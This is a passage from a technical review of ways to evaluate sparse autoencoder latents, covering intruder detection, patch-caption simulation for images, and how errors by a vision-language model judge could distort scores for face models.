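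The four activating passages have similar activation strengths, so the test can also show whether a latent is coherent when it fires weakly. Paulo and Belrose served as the human raters for 56 latents from a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% when the activations were strongest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. Claude usually did somewhat worse than they did, which suggests that it wasn't picking up patterns too obscure for people.

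Another method, which takes less compute and doesn't use a large language model, checks whether the activating passages have similar text embeddings. It performed close to chance except on the strongest activations, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human scores.

Intruder detection avoids errors in the description, but it can have other flaws. Paulo and Belrose highlight the activating words in four passages and random words in the intruder passage. They keep the number of highlights similar, which should prevent the kind of counting that Chen exploited, but highlights on unrelated words might still reveal the intruder. The method also can't show whether the network learned the property, so latents from a random network could pass.

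For faces, the test could use four photographs that activate a latent and one intruder that doesn't. If the latent seems to track beards, the intruder should show a clean-shaven man of about the same age as the men in the other photographs. Otherwise people could pick him out by his age without noticing the beards.

### Captions for parts of a picture

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted simulation to images. A picture has no words to mark, so they cut each one into a grid of 16 patches and had LLaVA, a vision-language model, describe the colours, shapes and textures in each. The rest of the procedure uses only these captions:

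1. Find the ten pictures that activate a latent most.
2. Give the explainer the captions for five of them, along with the latent's activation on each patch.
3. Give the judge the resulting description and the captions for the other five, mixed with those for five random pictures.
4. Have the judge predict the activation on every patch, and correlate its predictions with the true values.

The team applied this to three types of SAE, three image networks and three collections of pictures, mostly of animals and everyday objects. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. In one setting, shuffling the captions lowered the score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the result depended on what the captions described. But this control does not test whether an untrained SAE would have scored equally well.

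Sixteen people then did the same task by looking at the pictures instead of reading captions. Their scores correlated with the model's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), which is encouraging but very imprecise. The comparison covers 14 pictures and only two latents, one for branches and one for water. The model scored higher than the average person on both latents.

Across the 27 combinations, the explanation score didn't correlate strongly with any of the other metrics tested, such as reconstruction quality or the MonoSemanticity score. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that none of these metrics is enough on its own, which seems right. But the MonoSemanticity score barely separates trained SAEs from untrained ones, so the lack of a strong correlation with it isn't evidence against the explanation score.

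The low scores are also weaker evidence about SAEs in general than they seem, because the ReLU SAEs used about half of their 12,288 latents on each patch and the TopK SAEs about a fifth, so neither was sparse in the usual sense. The matching-pursuit SAEs used only about 100 latents per patch and had the best average score, about 0.35, compared with 0.26 for ReLU and 0.08 for TopK. But on planted features, matching-pursuit SAEs had recovered the true features poorly despite excellent reconstruction. A good explanation score might likewise come from latents that are easy to describe but don't match the network's own features.

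This method wouldn't work directly on face templates, because a template describes the whole photograph and a latent therefore has no activations for individual patches. Age would also be hard to recognise from captions of patches that show, for example, one cheek and part of an ear. Detection on whole photographs would be more natural.

### What explanations and labels each miss

The main advantage of explanations is that they have no fixed vocabulary. CelebA has no label for bindis, so its labels can't identify a latent that responds to them, but a model shown the photographs that most strongly activate that latent might well mention bindis. Explanations can also describe combinations, such as older men with beards, that a list of single attributes would split into separate labels.

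An average explanation score covers only the latents a dictionary has, so it can't show which ones are missing. If each latent in a face dictionary fired on one particular celebrity, the latents would be easy to describe, and the dictionary could get a nearly perfect score without a latent for glasses, smiling or age. Comparing the dictionary with labels for those attributes would reveal the gap.

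Explanations can also hide exceptions. For example, the eyewear latent fires on all glasses except sunglasses, so the activating photographs in a detection test would never show sunglasses. If 6.5% of faces have glasses and a fifth of those are sunglasses, about 88% of tests would also have none among the ten random photographs. In those tests, "wears glasses" would look like a perfect description, whereas a full set of labels would show that the latent misses 20% of faces with glasses.

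The two methods work well together, because annotators can turn a promising explanation into a new label and test the latent against it.

### When a model misjudges a face

No published study appears to have run the full procedure, with written descriptions and held-out predictions, on an SAE for face templates. A vision-language model would have to judge or caption the photographs, and its mistakes would affect the score. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own captions, which may cause a good latent to get a low score.

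Suppose a latent fires on exactly the people over 60, and the explainer describes it correctly. If the judge recognises 80% of these people and wrongly includes 5% of everyone else, the balanced accuracy is 0.875. If the judge recognises only 60% of the older people in one ethnic group, with the same 5% error rate for everyone else, the score for that group falls to 0.775. The latent would seem to work less well for that group, although the difference comes entirely from the judge's errors.

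The vision-language model's errors can also raise the score. Suppose the model treats grey hair as a sign of old age, and a latent fires on grey hair. As explainer, the model might describe the latent as "older people". As judge, it would then correctly predict that the latent fires on a grey-haired man of forty, so the wrong description would get an excellent score. A different judge would help only if it didn't make the same mistake, but darkening the man's hair in the photograph would expose the error.

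The existing face studies have a related weakness because they used models such as DeepFace and CLIP to check their latents. When DeepFace did not classify a third of the top photographs for "bald white men" as White, the error could have been in either the latent or DeepFace.

Researchers can measure some of these errors before they score any latents. Multi-PIE records each person's year of birth, so they could check a model's age estimates against real ages, though the dataset has few older faces (the average age is 28). For race, they could compare the model's answers with FairFace's labels group by group. Those labels record what crowd workers perceived, so the comparison would show where the model and the workers disagree, but not always which is wrong.
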